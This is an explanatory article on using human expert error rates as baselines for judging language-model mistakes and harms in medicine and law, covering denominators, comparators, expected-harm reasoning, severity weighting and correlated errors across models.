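# Human expert error rates as baselines for language-model mistakes and harms

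## What an expert error baseline is

An expert error baseline is the rate at which qualified people get a task wrong, used as a standard for judging a machine on the same task. For language models, those people are usually doctors, lawyers or researchers. Companies quote such baselines when they launch products, and regulators have started to consider similar approaches. In August 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, published a discussion paper on testing generative AI devices through a competency assessment loosely based on how physicians train and qualify.

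### One claim, taken apart

A typical claim is that the best language models err less often than general physicians on difficult outpatient questions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) offers unusually detailed evidence for this claim. The paper introduces a test built from 100 medical cases, and a later version adds a 2026 randomized study in which 101 US physicians worked on the same cases. The leading models, used alone, outscored the physicians, including those who could consult a model.

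What that result means depends on which experts made the errors, which cases they were working on, who counted the errors and how the right answer was defined.

The errors were made by 101 fully qualified generalists, most of them in internal medicine, family medicine or emergency medicine. The researchers recruited them through social media and the mailing lists of academic hospitals. The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had chosen to ask a specialist for advice. Three physicians sampled a database of 4,356 consultations and picked 149 candidates, and the final set has ten cases from each of ten specialties. A doctor who does badly on these cases may do well with other patients, and Wu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to straightforward visits.

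Physicians and models wrote their plans as free text, and an automated grader built on Google's Gemini models matched each plan against a list of possible actions for that case. The grader agreed with three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance). That is reassuring, but the grader only had to decide whether a plan contained an item on a list. AI graders can do far worse at giving absolute scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes another automated system for grading medical answers, cites a finding by Nasser of almost no agreement between models on such scores (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Wu and colleagues also concede that their grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it.

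For every case, three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, set the answer key by rating each possible action on a nine-point scale. Leaving out an action that scored 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less was an error of commission. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three physicians judged it so.

Wu and colleagues report that the models' plans for 100 hand-picked referral cases matched the specialists' lists better than the generalists' plans did. This favors the models, but it is a much narrower claim than "models err less often than doctors", and Wu and colleagues caution against reading their figures as rates of events in real clinics.

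### Counting errors and counting harm

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. A harm rate is the share of cases in which an error injured someone, or could have, and a writer has to specify which. NOHARM measured potential harm and found that language models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.

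*Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* (Jennane, Madani and colleagues, 2011) shows how much error and injury rates can differ, and how much the choice of denominator matters. The small study followed 63 patients on a 12-bed ward for six weeks. Staff wrote 4,942 drug orders, and the researchers found 492 errors across all stages from ordering to monitoring, and eight injuries. The yearly figures below scale the six-week counts up to 52 weeks.

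| Unit | Errors | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 orders | 10 | 0.16 |
| Per 100 admissions | 780 | 12.6 |
| Per 1,000 patient-days | 967 | 15.7 |
| Per year on this ward | about 4,300 | about 70 |

Every row describes the same work, which could be reported as nearly eight errors per patient or as 90% of orders without errors. (The per-patient figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers left out patients who died or moved elsewhere before any error was found.) Nearly three-quarters of the errors concerned the route of administration, a category that can include orders that don't state how to give the drug. Few errors of any type reached a patient, but two of the eight injuries were fatal.

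The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a doctor writes 20 orders for a patient and gets 10% of them wrong, for a total of two errors. A model drafts 50 orders for the same patient and gets 6% wrong, for a total of three. The model has a lower error rate per order but makes more errors per patient. If it is also cheap enough that the clinic sees five times as many patients, total yearly errors rise more than sevenfold, although many of those patients might otherwise have received no care.

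Stating a result as a yearly total can make it more persuasive. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran the study with OpenAI, whose model powered the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, which is equivalent to sparing one visit in 18 an error, or 22,000 visits a year across the chain. The result also implies that, without the tool, about a third of the visits that reviewers rated contained a diagnostic error, which none of these figures shows directly.

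Researchers have long studied medication errors without agreeing on a unit for counting them. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, a comparison of two ways of running a computerized prescribing system, counts errors by patient-day, by medication-day, by order and by ordered medication. In the patient-day count, a day with five wrong drugs counts the same as a day with one. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a systematic review of outpatient care, found studies that reported prescribing error rates from 0% to 91% of medications, and one that reported 2,073 errors without a denominator.

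This form of argument is familiar from comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers. Those comparisons usually use crashes per million miles, but professional work has no shared unit like the mile.

The gap is clearest in loose claims about hallucination, meaning false content that a model presents as fact. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that models probably hallucinate less than humans, but first said "It really depends how you measure it", according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. It does depend on that, because nobody has an agreed count of the occasions on which a person could have made something up.

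A lower error rate does not necessarily bring a lower harm rate. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomized trial of the same tool at the Kenyan clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers more often rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when clinicians had the tool. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients, against 2.0% in the control group. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician and NOHARM co-author, sees this as better process without better outcomes. That reading is fair but slightly too firm, because after adjustment for clinic and clinician the estimate favored the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Failures were rare enough that even a trial of this size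 could have missed a modest benefit.

### Terms for reading a comparison

In diagnosis, a single error rate combines missed conditions with false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the expert correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the expert correctly clears. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 scans, 20 of which show a clot. The radiologist finds 18 of the clots and wrongly reports a clot in 9 of the other 180 scans. Sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 95%, and the overall error rate is 5.5%. A program that never reported a clot would have an error rate of only 10%, even though it would miss every clot.

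The reference standard is the answer that the researchers treat as correct. For a suspected tumor, it might be the result of a biopsy. For the NOHARM cases, it was the judgment of three physicians, which is less certain because another three might have rated some actions differently.

Case mix means the proportions of easy, hard, common and rare cases in a set. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a diagnostic tool that got 83% of its test cases right, while doctors using reference works got 36%, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). The cases were complex, so the result doesn't mean that doctors misdiagnose 64% of their patients. An error rate from a hard set applies only to that set unless someone reweights it to match everyday work.

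The expert pool is the group of professionals whose performance forms the baseline. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the tool beat general physicians, but specialists in the relevant disease might have set a higher baseline. The clinicians in Nairobi were mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then serve a supervised internship. Some baselines use no experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking general AI abilities, recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model could beat that sample on a legal or medical question and still be worse than any competent practitioner.

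A concurrent comparator is a group of humans tested in the same study as the model, on the same cases and with the same scoring. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that people and models should get the same instructions, response format and tools. The NOHARM study comes close to this, since its physicians received nearly the same instructions that the models received in one test condition. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualified them, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the model's.

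A historical comparator is a human result borrowed from an earlier study. Borrowing a result is cheaper than collecting a new one, but much easier to get wrong. One number that could be borrowed comes from *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, in which Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) studied 302,837 hospital admissions of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions. They estimated that an emergency department had potentially missed the diagnosis in 3.2% of them. They used insurance claims, without medical records, and counted a potential error when an emergency department had sent the patient home in the nine days before admission, then subtracted the ordinary background rate of such visits. With a 30-day window, the figure is 5.3%.

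Suppose a developer finds that a model misses 3% of diagnoses in a set of written cases, and compares this with the 3.2%. The two figures are barely comparable, because the patients, the definition of a miss and the way of finding one all differ. The choice of window alone changes the human figure by two-thirds. A baseline from the same study as the model can also mislead if the cases are odd or the doctors unrepresentative, but at least the model and the doctors are judged on the same cases.

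### Compared with whom

"Better than the alternative" has at least four meanings, because a model can stand in for different things. The NOHARM study includes a comparator for each of these four.

- **The unaided professional.** This comparison matters if the model would do the job instead of a person. "Unaided" usually means without AI, since the NOHARM physicians in this condition could still search the internet and consult reference works.
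- **The professional using the model.** This is the one to look at when a clinic or a law firm is deciding whether to buy a tool for its staff. In the NOHARM study physicians with access to AI did better than physicians without it, and still worse than the leading models alone. They often left good suggestions out of their plans. Had they adopted everything the model put forward, their plans would have outscored both their own and the model's.
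- **An earlier model.** A developer replacing one version with another may care mostly about whether errors went down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts previously released model scores as a reference point when a human baseline is not feasible. The catch is that a model can improve on its predecessor for years and remain worse than a professional.
- **No help at all.** Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary plan that did nothing in any case. It carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they evaluated. For a patient who cannot get an appointment this may be the fairest comparison of the four. For the patients behind these cases it was not the real alternative, because a specialist was going to answer.

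Evidence about one comparator does not transfer to another. The finding that every model beat doing nothing gives a hospital no reason to replace its doctors, and a disappointing result for doctors using a chatbot is weak evidence about the chatbot alone. In much of the public argument, people switch between comparators without saying so.

### Three positions

Some people think professional error is the right yardstick because the realistic alternative to a fallible model is a person who also makes mistakes. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla go furthest, arguing in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at providing care, and that keeping humans in the loop may make results worse, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

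Others hold that human error cannot excuse a model's errors, even if the model's average error rate is low. They argue that a model's mistakes may differ in kind from a professional's, that a single model can repeat one mistake across thousands of users, and that a professional is accountable for errors in ways that a model is not.

The remaining position is that most current baselines are too poorly measured to settle the matter. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of superhuman performance.

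## The case for judging models against professionals

The case rests on the view that a model's errors count against it only if they leave people worse off than they would have been without it. If a patient, a clinic or a regulator refuses to use a model, the illness or the eviction notice remains. Either somebody else deals with it or nobody does, and both carry risks.

Each option's expected harm is the sum of *p* × *s* over everything that can go wrong, where *p* is the probability of each problem and *s* is its severity.

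*Expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ*

The model is the better choice if the sum is lower with it than without it. When the alternative is no help at all, the sum without the model consists of the problems that nobody catches.

If this is the right test, insisting on an error-free model can lead to deaths, because the alternative also involves errors. The harm from refusing a model is also easy to overlook. Patients may know to blame a chatbot that misled them, but those who get sicker on a waiting list may never learn that a chatbot would have caught the problem.

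### An imperfect model against a month's wait

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, described this choice in practical terms in an interview for Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). He asked, what if seeing a human costs $500 or takes a month, and the AI is free and available now?

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate one possible answer. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain symptom have something serious. A doctor misses 10% of the serious cases, and a model misses 30%. If patients wait a month to be seen, half of the serious cases get much worse in that time. A patient loses 100 days of good health if a serious case is caught too late or never caught, and two days if there is a false alarm.

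| Option | Serious case caught too late or never | False alarm | Expected harm per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor today | 1% | 10% | 1.2 days |
| Model today | 3% | 20% | 3.4 days |
| Doctor in a month | 5.5% | 10% | 5.7 days |
| No advice | 10% | 0% | 10 days |

For the model, the sum is 0.03 × 100 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.4. The 5.5% for the delayed appointment combines the half of serious cases that worsen during the wait with the tenth of the remaining serious cases that the doctor then misses.

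The model misses three times as many serious cases as the doctor and raises twice as many false alarms. It is still the better choice for a patient who would otherwise wait a month, but not for one who can see a doctor today. The waiting patient does even better by asking the model and keeping the appointment, which lowers the expected harm to a little over two days, as long as false reassurance from the model doesn't lead anyone to cancel.

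The result depends on how fast the illness progresses. If only a fifth of serious cases worsened during the month, waiting for the doctor would result in 3.0 lost days, slightly fewer than using the model alone.

### Who argues this way

In *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (*The New York Times*, January 2026), Wachter warned against setting "an impossibly high bar" for AI, far above the one doctors set for themselves, and wrote that "A.I. doesn't have to be perfect to be better." In *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), a Tradeoffs podcast interview about his new book, he borrowed Joe Biden's line about being compared with the alternative and not with the Almighty, and added that in many cases the alternative "is not very good".

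Wachter supports this comparison with evidence about harm and access. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *A Giant Leap*, he writes that medical mistakes severely harm or kill nearly a million Americans a year. That total is hard to use as a baseline for chatbots because it has no denominator and covers all of American medicine, including surgery and much else that no chatbot would replace. His evidence about access is more convincing. He cites a study which found that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day to deliver all the recommended preventive care, before seeing anyone who was ill. He sees AI as an extension of what medicine did with nurse practitioners, who have less training than doctors, cost less, and took on work that doctors had no time for.

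Wachter checks AI's answers before acting on them, and he says in the same essay that regulators should closely vet AI that works without a clinician's supervision. He, Alon Bergman and Ezekiel Emanuel have also proposed licensing such systems much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026). Such a license would make the comparison with professionals part of the law.

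Wachter expects doctors with AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and three co-authors reject that ranking in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay of August 2026. They rely partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a human reduced performance on tasks where AI alone did better than humans alone. If the same holds in clinics, having a doctor check the model is not automatically the safe choice, and the table needs a separate line for its expected harm. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters. Two of them also have money at stake. As Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes, Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

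Companies make the access argument too. The startup Doctronic is running a pilot with Utah in which AI renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions. Its two chief executives wrote that the greatest risk in healthcare is to keep relying on a system that can't meet demand. They would profit if regulators agreed. In April 2026 the state's medical board urged Utah to suspend the pilot, calling it a potential danger to residents, but the agencies in charge declined, citing its safeguards. A human still had to approve every renewal at that stage, so the pilot had not yet tested what happens when the AI works alone.

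In law, reformers rely even more on the argument about access. US states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, and reformers say these rules keep useful software from people who have no lawyer. An article from Thomson Reuters describes most people's choice as "between an AI tool and nothing". The company sells a legal AI assistant, CoCounsel, and promotes its use by legal aid groups in the podcast *How AI Is Helping Legal Aid Serve 50% More Clients*. In *Scaling Justice*, also published by Thomson Reuters, Markovich and Ebron (2025) argue that current regulation may protect lawyers' business model at consumers' expense. In *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, Markovich (2026) objects to rules that target a tool's existence rather than its risk of hurting someone, which is close to asking regulators to apply the formula.

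Colorado's attorney regulation office has said it will generally not pursue the developers of certain legal-help tools for practicing law without a license, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Law*. Outside the industry, the Nuffield Foundation sees a strong case for AI in the parts of the justice system under the most pressure, where courts have long backlogs and legal aid is short of capacity (*AI and justice*, 2026).

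Dario Amodei's remark that models probably hallucinate less than humans concerns how often people err rather than access. He added, "but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), which credits TechCrunch for the quote. He was speaking at the developer event where Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models, so he too had a commercial interest.

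The first half of that remark is about *p* in the formula. The second half may well be about *s*, since users are less likely to catch errors of a kind they don't expect, and uncaught errors tend to do more damage. Even if Amodei is right on both counts, a model could still be more harmful than a human. The remark also compares models with "humans," which is a very loose baseline.

### The charge of a double standard

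Defenders of AI often add that critics condemn machines for mistakes they would forgive in people. At an event described in the Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* (2026), Wachter pointed to driverless cars, whose every mistake draws intense scrutiny even though their overall safety record may be better than human drivers'.

Philosophers have debated a version of this charge about transparency, meaning how far anyone can see the reasons behind a decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Doctors and judges often act on hunches they can't fully explain, and society accepts this. If a program is at least as transparent as they are, anyone who demands more from it should explain why.

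Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues suggest that people are more troubled by opaque algorithms than by human judgment because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, according to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society. This would explain the double standard but not justify it.

The same reasoning applies to errors. If a hospital accepts radiologists who miss 5% of tumors but rejects a program that misses 4% on the same scans, it has to justify the choice by some difference other than the miss rate.

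There may be good reason to require more transparency from algorithms than from people. Günther and Kasirzadeh defend this double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* and describe two kinds of situations where algorithms should meet the higher requirement. More generally, the inference from "acceptable in a person" to "acceptable in a machine" holds only if there is no other relevant difference between the two. People may accept a doctor's opaque judgment because they trust the doctor's training, or because one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, while a fault in a model can recur for all of its users.

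A regulator who holds models to a higher standard than doctors can demand either fewer errors or better evidence about how many errors they make. The formula counts against demanding fewer errors whenever that would keep out a model that reduces harm. Demanding better evidence fits the formula well, because nobody can calculate the sum for a model whose error probabilities are unknown, whereas doctors have a long, if badly measured, track record. Wachter's call for close vetting seems to be a demand for better evidence. The drawback is that patients go without the model during testing.

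### What the user would otherwise have had

Everything so far depends on a factual premise about the alternative, and the people who make the argument rarely check it.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, answered the enthusiasts by asking Axios whether anyone with chest pain would "really want to go to the ER and be treated by an LLM". In an emergency room today, the alternative to an LLM is a doctor. Wachter is thinking of people who can't get an appointment, so he and Whyte can both be right about different patients. Even Wachter's patients don't all face a choice between AI and nothing. He says that Americans with good insurance can get in to see a doctor, and that those without it often end up in the emergency room, which is expensive but has doctors.

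A regulator has to decide for all of these people at once. In the worked example, suppose that some of the model's users would have seen a doctor today and the rest would have waited a month. The model alone then lowers total harm only if less than about half of its users are in the first group. Above that share, it raises total harm, even though it still helps everyone who would have waited.

OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Hardly anyone knows what proportion of them would otherwise have consulted a professional. Many would probably have searched the web, and for them the right comparator is a search engine.

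The evidence in law is better but still incomplete. The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot* cites a 2022 Legal Services Corporation estimate that low-income Americans got inadequate help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. The figure supports the reformers, but it combines inadequate help with no help. It includes a tenant who got ten minutes with an overworked adviser, and for that tenant a model has to give better help than the adviser did in that time. The reformers' argument exactly fits other people, such as Nicole Silverberg, a litigant in Las Vegas who turned to AI after she failed to find a lawyer who would take her case without payment up front.

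The law reform charity JUSTICE surveyed people in Britain about this use of chatbots. Of 3,287 respondents, 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those had asked a chatbot about it. Many had problems with housing, debt or employment that legal aid largely doesn't cover (JUSTICE, *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, 2026), so it's plausible that a lot of them had no lawyer to turn to. But some people without legal aid can pay a lawyer or go to an advice charity. Chatbot use was also much more common among the young. 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds with a recent problem had used one, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64 (JUSTICE, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*). The users may therefore differ from the people with the greatest unmet need.

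Data on the model's performance is often missing too. One researcher examined 45 AI tools for the justice system and found public evaluation data for only seven, according to Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*. Good results on one task are also weak evidence of how a model will do on another. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Elizabeth Nolan Brown describes models beating doctors at diagnosis, then criticizes laws in Nevada and Illinois that restrict AI therapy. Whether those laws do harm depends on how well chatbots perform as therapists and how many people can get a human therapist, and tests of diagnosis don't measure either of these.

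Studies can also compare a model with the wrong alternative. The do-nothing plan in NOHARM represents a patient with no doctor. The physicians who were compared with MAI-DxO, an earlier Microsoft diagnostic tool, had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

Finally, introducing a model can change the alternative it is judged against. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* describes a triage chatbot built by a specialist named Pandolfino, who has licensed a different AI model to the device maker Medtronic. Patients with worrying symptoms see him right away, and the rest get a call from a nurse practitioner or physician assistant within a week. The chatbot helps even patients who end up seeing a doctor, because it shortens their wait.

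Using a model can also lead to fewer doctors. Wachter says that a health care leader today would conclude that "we can't afford all of these humans". If a clinic hires fewer doctors because it has a model, its patients will face a choice between the model and nothing, but the clinic will have created that choice, so it can't justify the model by pointing out that there is no doctor. The fair comparison is between the model and the doctor the clinic could have hired for the same money.

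## The case against excusing a model by human error

Someone can accept the expected-harm formula and still reject the argument that a model's errors are excusable because doctors err more often. An error rate is only one input to the formula, and the formula doesn't cover who gets hurt or who is accountable. Critics often raise several objections on these grounds at once, but each needs different evidence.

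| Objection | What evidence could settle | What remains a moral or legal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Models make a different kind of error | Which injuries follow from the errors | How much worse one injury is than another |
| One model repeats its errors across many users | How often cases fail together | Whether one disaster is worse than the same harm spread out |
| Model errors are harder to notice | How often users catch them | Who has a duty to check |
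| The errors fall on different people | Who gets hurt, and how often | Whether a lower total justifies more harm to some |
| Nobody answers for them | Whether victims get compensation | Who ought to answer |

### Errors of a different kind

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) contrasts how doctors and models fail. Burned-out or tired doctors report more major errors, and doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Models fabricate content, change their answers when someone reorders the clinical facts, and go along with unsafe premises. In law, a model can cite a case that never existed.

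A difference between a model's errors and a human expert's matters if the model's typical errors do more damage. The difference is not a fault in itself, since a patient who gets the wrong drug is no better off if the mistake is one that humans often make. The usual way to compare the damage is severity weighting, in which researchers sort the errors into grades, multiply the number in each grade by a weight for the harm it does, and add up the results.

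In this invented example, two systems each handle 10,000 cases and make 100 errors.

| Grade of error | Days of good health lost per error | Errors by system A | Errors by system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 90 | 60 |
| Moderate | 10 | 9 | 20 |
| Severe | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Total harm | | 280 days | 2,260 days |

Systems A and B both have an error rate of 1%, but B does eight times as much harm. If B's mix of errors stayed the same, it would do as much harm as A with only about 12 errors.

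This result depends heavily on the weights. If they were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 10 and 100, B would do only about 1.4 times as much harm as A. No experiment can establish how many rashes are as bad as one stroke, so researchers who use severity weights should publish them and show whether different weights would change the ranking.

The NOHARM test of medical advice, by Wu and colleagues, combines precision (the share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate) and recall (the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes) into one score, with both weighted by severity. Most of the models' severe errors were omissions, which doctors also make, so a model's strangest errors are not necessarily its worst.

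Doctors and models make different kinds of mistakes, which can be useful if they check each other's work. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared five models' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones presumably miss fewer diagnoses that a doctor would catch.

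The benefit of a second opinion disappears if the model replaces the clinician, and it can shrink even if the clinician stays. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model that answered after the clinician repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, against 3% when it answered first. They want each hospital to count how often clinician and model are wrong on the same case before it adopts a model. In their hypothetical example, the clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital's audit finds that both are wrong in 1.5%. The second opinion is therefore worth less than it would be if the errors were independent.

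### One mistake, many users

Suppose 10,000 patients either see a thousand different doctors or all ask one model, and the chance of a wrong answer is 1% either way. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely, the expected number of errors is 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total will almost always be between 70 and 130.

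Suppose a system has a 99% chance of getting all 10,000 cases right and a 1% chance of getting them all wrong. The average is still 100 errors, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. For *n* cases, an error probability of *p* and a correlation of *ρ* between the errors in any two cases,

*Standard deviation = √(n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ])*

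Setting *ρ* to 0 or 1 gives the two results above. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 100, and would be very hard to detect in a small sample.

If each error does the same damage no matter how many others occur, the two systems have the same expected harm. That assumption often fails, because a hospital that can handle 100 extra emergencies over a year can't handle 10,000. If it does hold, whether to make an extra effort to avoid a rare disaster is a moral question, and someone who cares only about total harm has no reason to.

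Correlated errors also undermine the comparison with professionals. If a system has a 99% chance of getting every case right and a 1% chance of getting every case wrong, someone who tests it once will probably see no errors and conclude that it is far better than any doctor.

Defenders of models reply, with good reason, that developers can find a repeated error once and correct it for everybody, while a hospital that discovers one doctor's bad habit can correct only that doctor. In the example, if somebody notices the total failure and switches the system off after 500 cases, the expected number of errors falls from 100 to 5. Correlated errors are then much better than independent ones, which somebody has to find one at a time.

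A test of an AI safety net in Kenyan clinics gives a rough idea of how much a central revision can achieve. Korom and colleagues found that 35–40% of visits initially ended with one of the tool's red alerts unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. After the clinics made the tool more reliable and began active deployment, the share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. Because the software changes and the deployment happened together, the software changes may explain only part of the drop. The alerts also concerned the clinicians' mistakes, not the model's.

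The reply depends on somebody noticing the error. A total failure is easy to spot, but a model could give the wrong dose for one rare combination of drugs for years without anyone noticing. An update can also introduce a new error for every user at once, which is one reason Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after any material version change.

### Whether different models fail together

Using several models spreads the risk only to the extent that their errors are independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested for independence on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Errors in repeated answers from a single model correlated at 0.91, so people who ask one model the same question get nearly the same mistake. The correlation between different models was lower, at 0.59, but 30 answers from different models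 still carried only as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

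Random choice is a weak standard because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to both people and models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this using 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, the other 36 were used to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs whose writing had the most similar sequential patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. An excess remains after the correction, but it is much smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

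Recent frontier models also seem to share more of their errors than older, weaker ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which means, roughly, that when one was wrong, another was also wrong more than half the time.

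Some of the errors that models share may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong on that question, and the better the models are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that comes from the key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an audit that flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible mistakes in the key, and removing them barely changed the result. But those small models made many real errors, so the check is less reassuring for models that are right 92% of the time.

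Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Strong models don't always fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 62 tasks, and the deviations of the two best, a Claude and a Gemini, correlated at only 0.12. The weakest models' deviations correlated with one another at about 0.90. This is the reverse of the pattern in the exam data, though 62 tasks is a small sample.

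### Whether professionals share mistakes

Doctors read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so their errors aren't independent either. For years, thousands of doctors made the same mistake for the same reason when they gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that three older models' errors correlated at 0.77 across forecasts of 568 events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the human range comes from a 2014 paper. Spiro also defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who give every event a 40% chance, with tiny independent variations, would therefore have almost perfectly correlated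 errors, because neither knows the outcomes in advance. Humans would need to forecast the same events and be scored the same way for the gap to mean much.

Some medical studies give more direct evidence of shared human error.

- In *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department*, ten physicians looked at scans that included nine cancers that the emergency department had missed. Each found between two and four, with a median of two. Any two physicians who found two each must have had at least five misses in common.
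- In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, most of the senior physicians and most of the mid-level ones got the same 17 of 40 cases wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 13 of those 17 right.
- In the data that Zöller and colleagues analyzed, individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and groups of five failed in 22%. If physicians erred independently, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. The groups' combined lists had room for only five diagnoses, which may have squeezed out some correct ones, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

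All of these cases were unusually hard or selected for teaching, and one would expect people to fail together on hard cases. Programs written by different people also fail together. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of one program failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Zöller and colleagues found that models' wrong diagnoses matched those of other models more often than those of physicians, but this doesn't show how often two physicians make the same wrong diagnosis. The difference between models and professionals is probably one of degree, since professionals who trained alike may also share errors, but one model with millions of users is a more extreme case.

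### Errors that are harder to notice

An error that somebody catches in time usually does little harm. Suppose doctors err in 5% of cases and colleagues catch half of those errors, while a model errs in 4% of cases and its users catch a quarter. The model errs less often, but 3% of its cases end with an uncaught error, compared with 2.5% of the doctors' cases.

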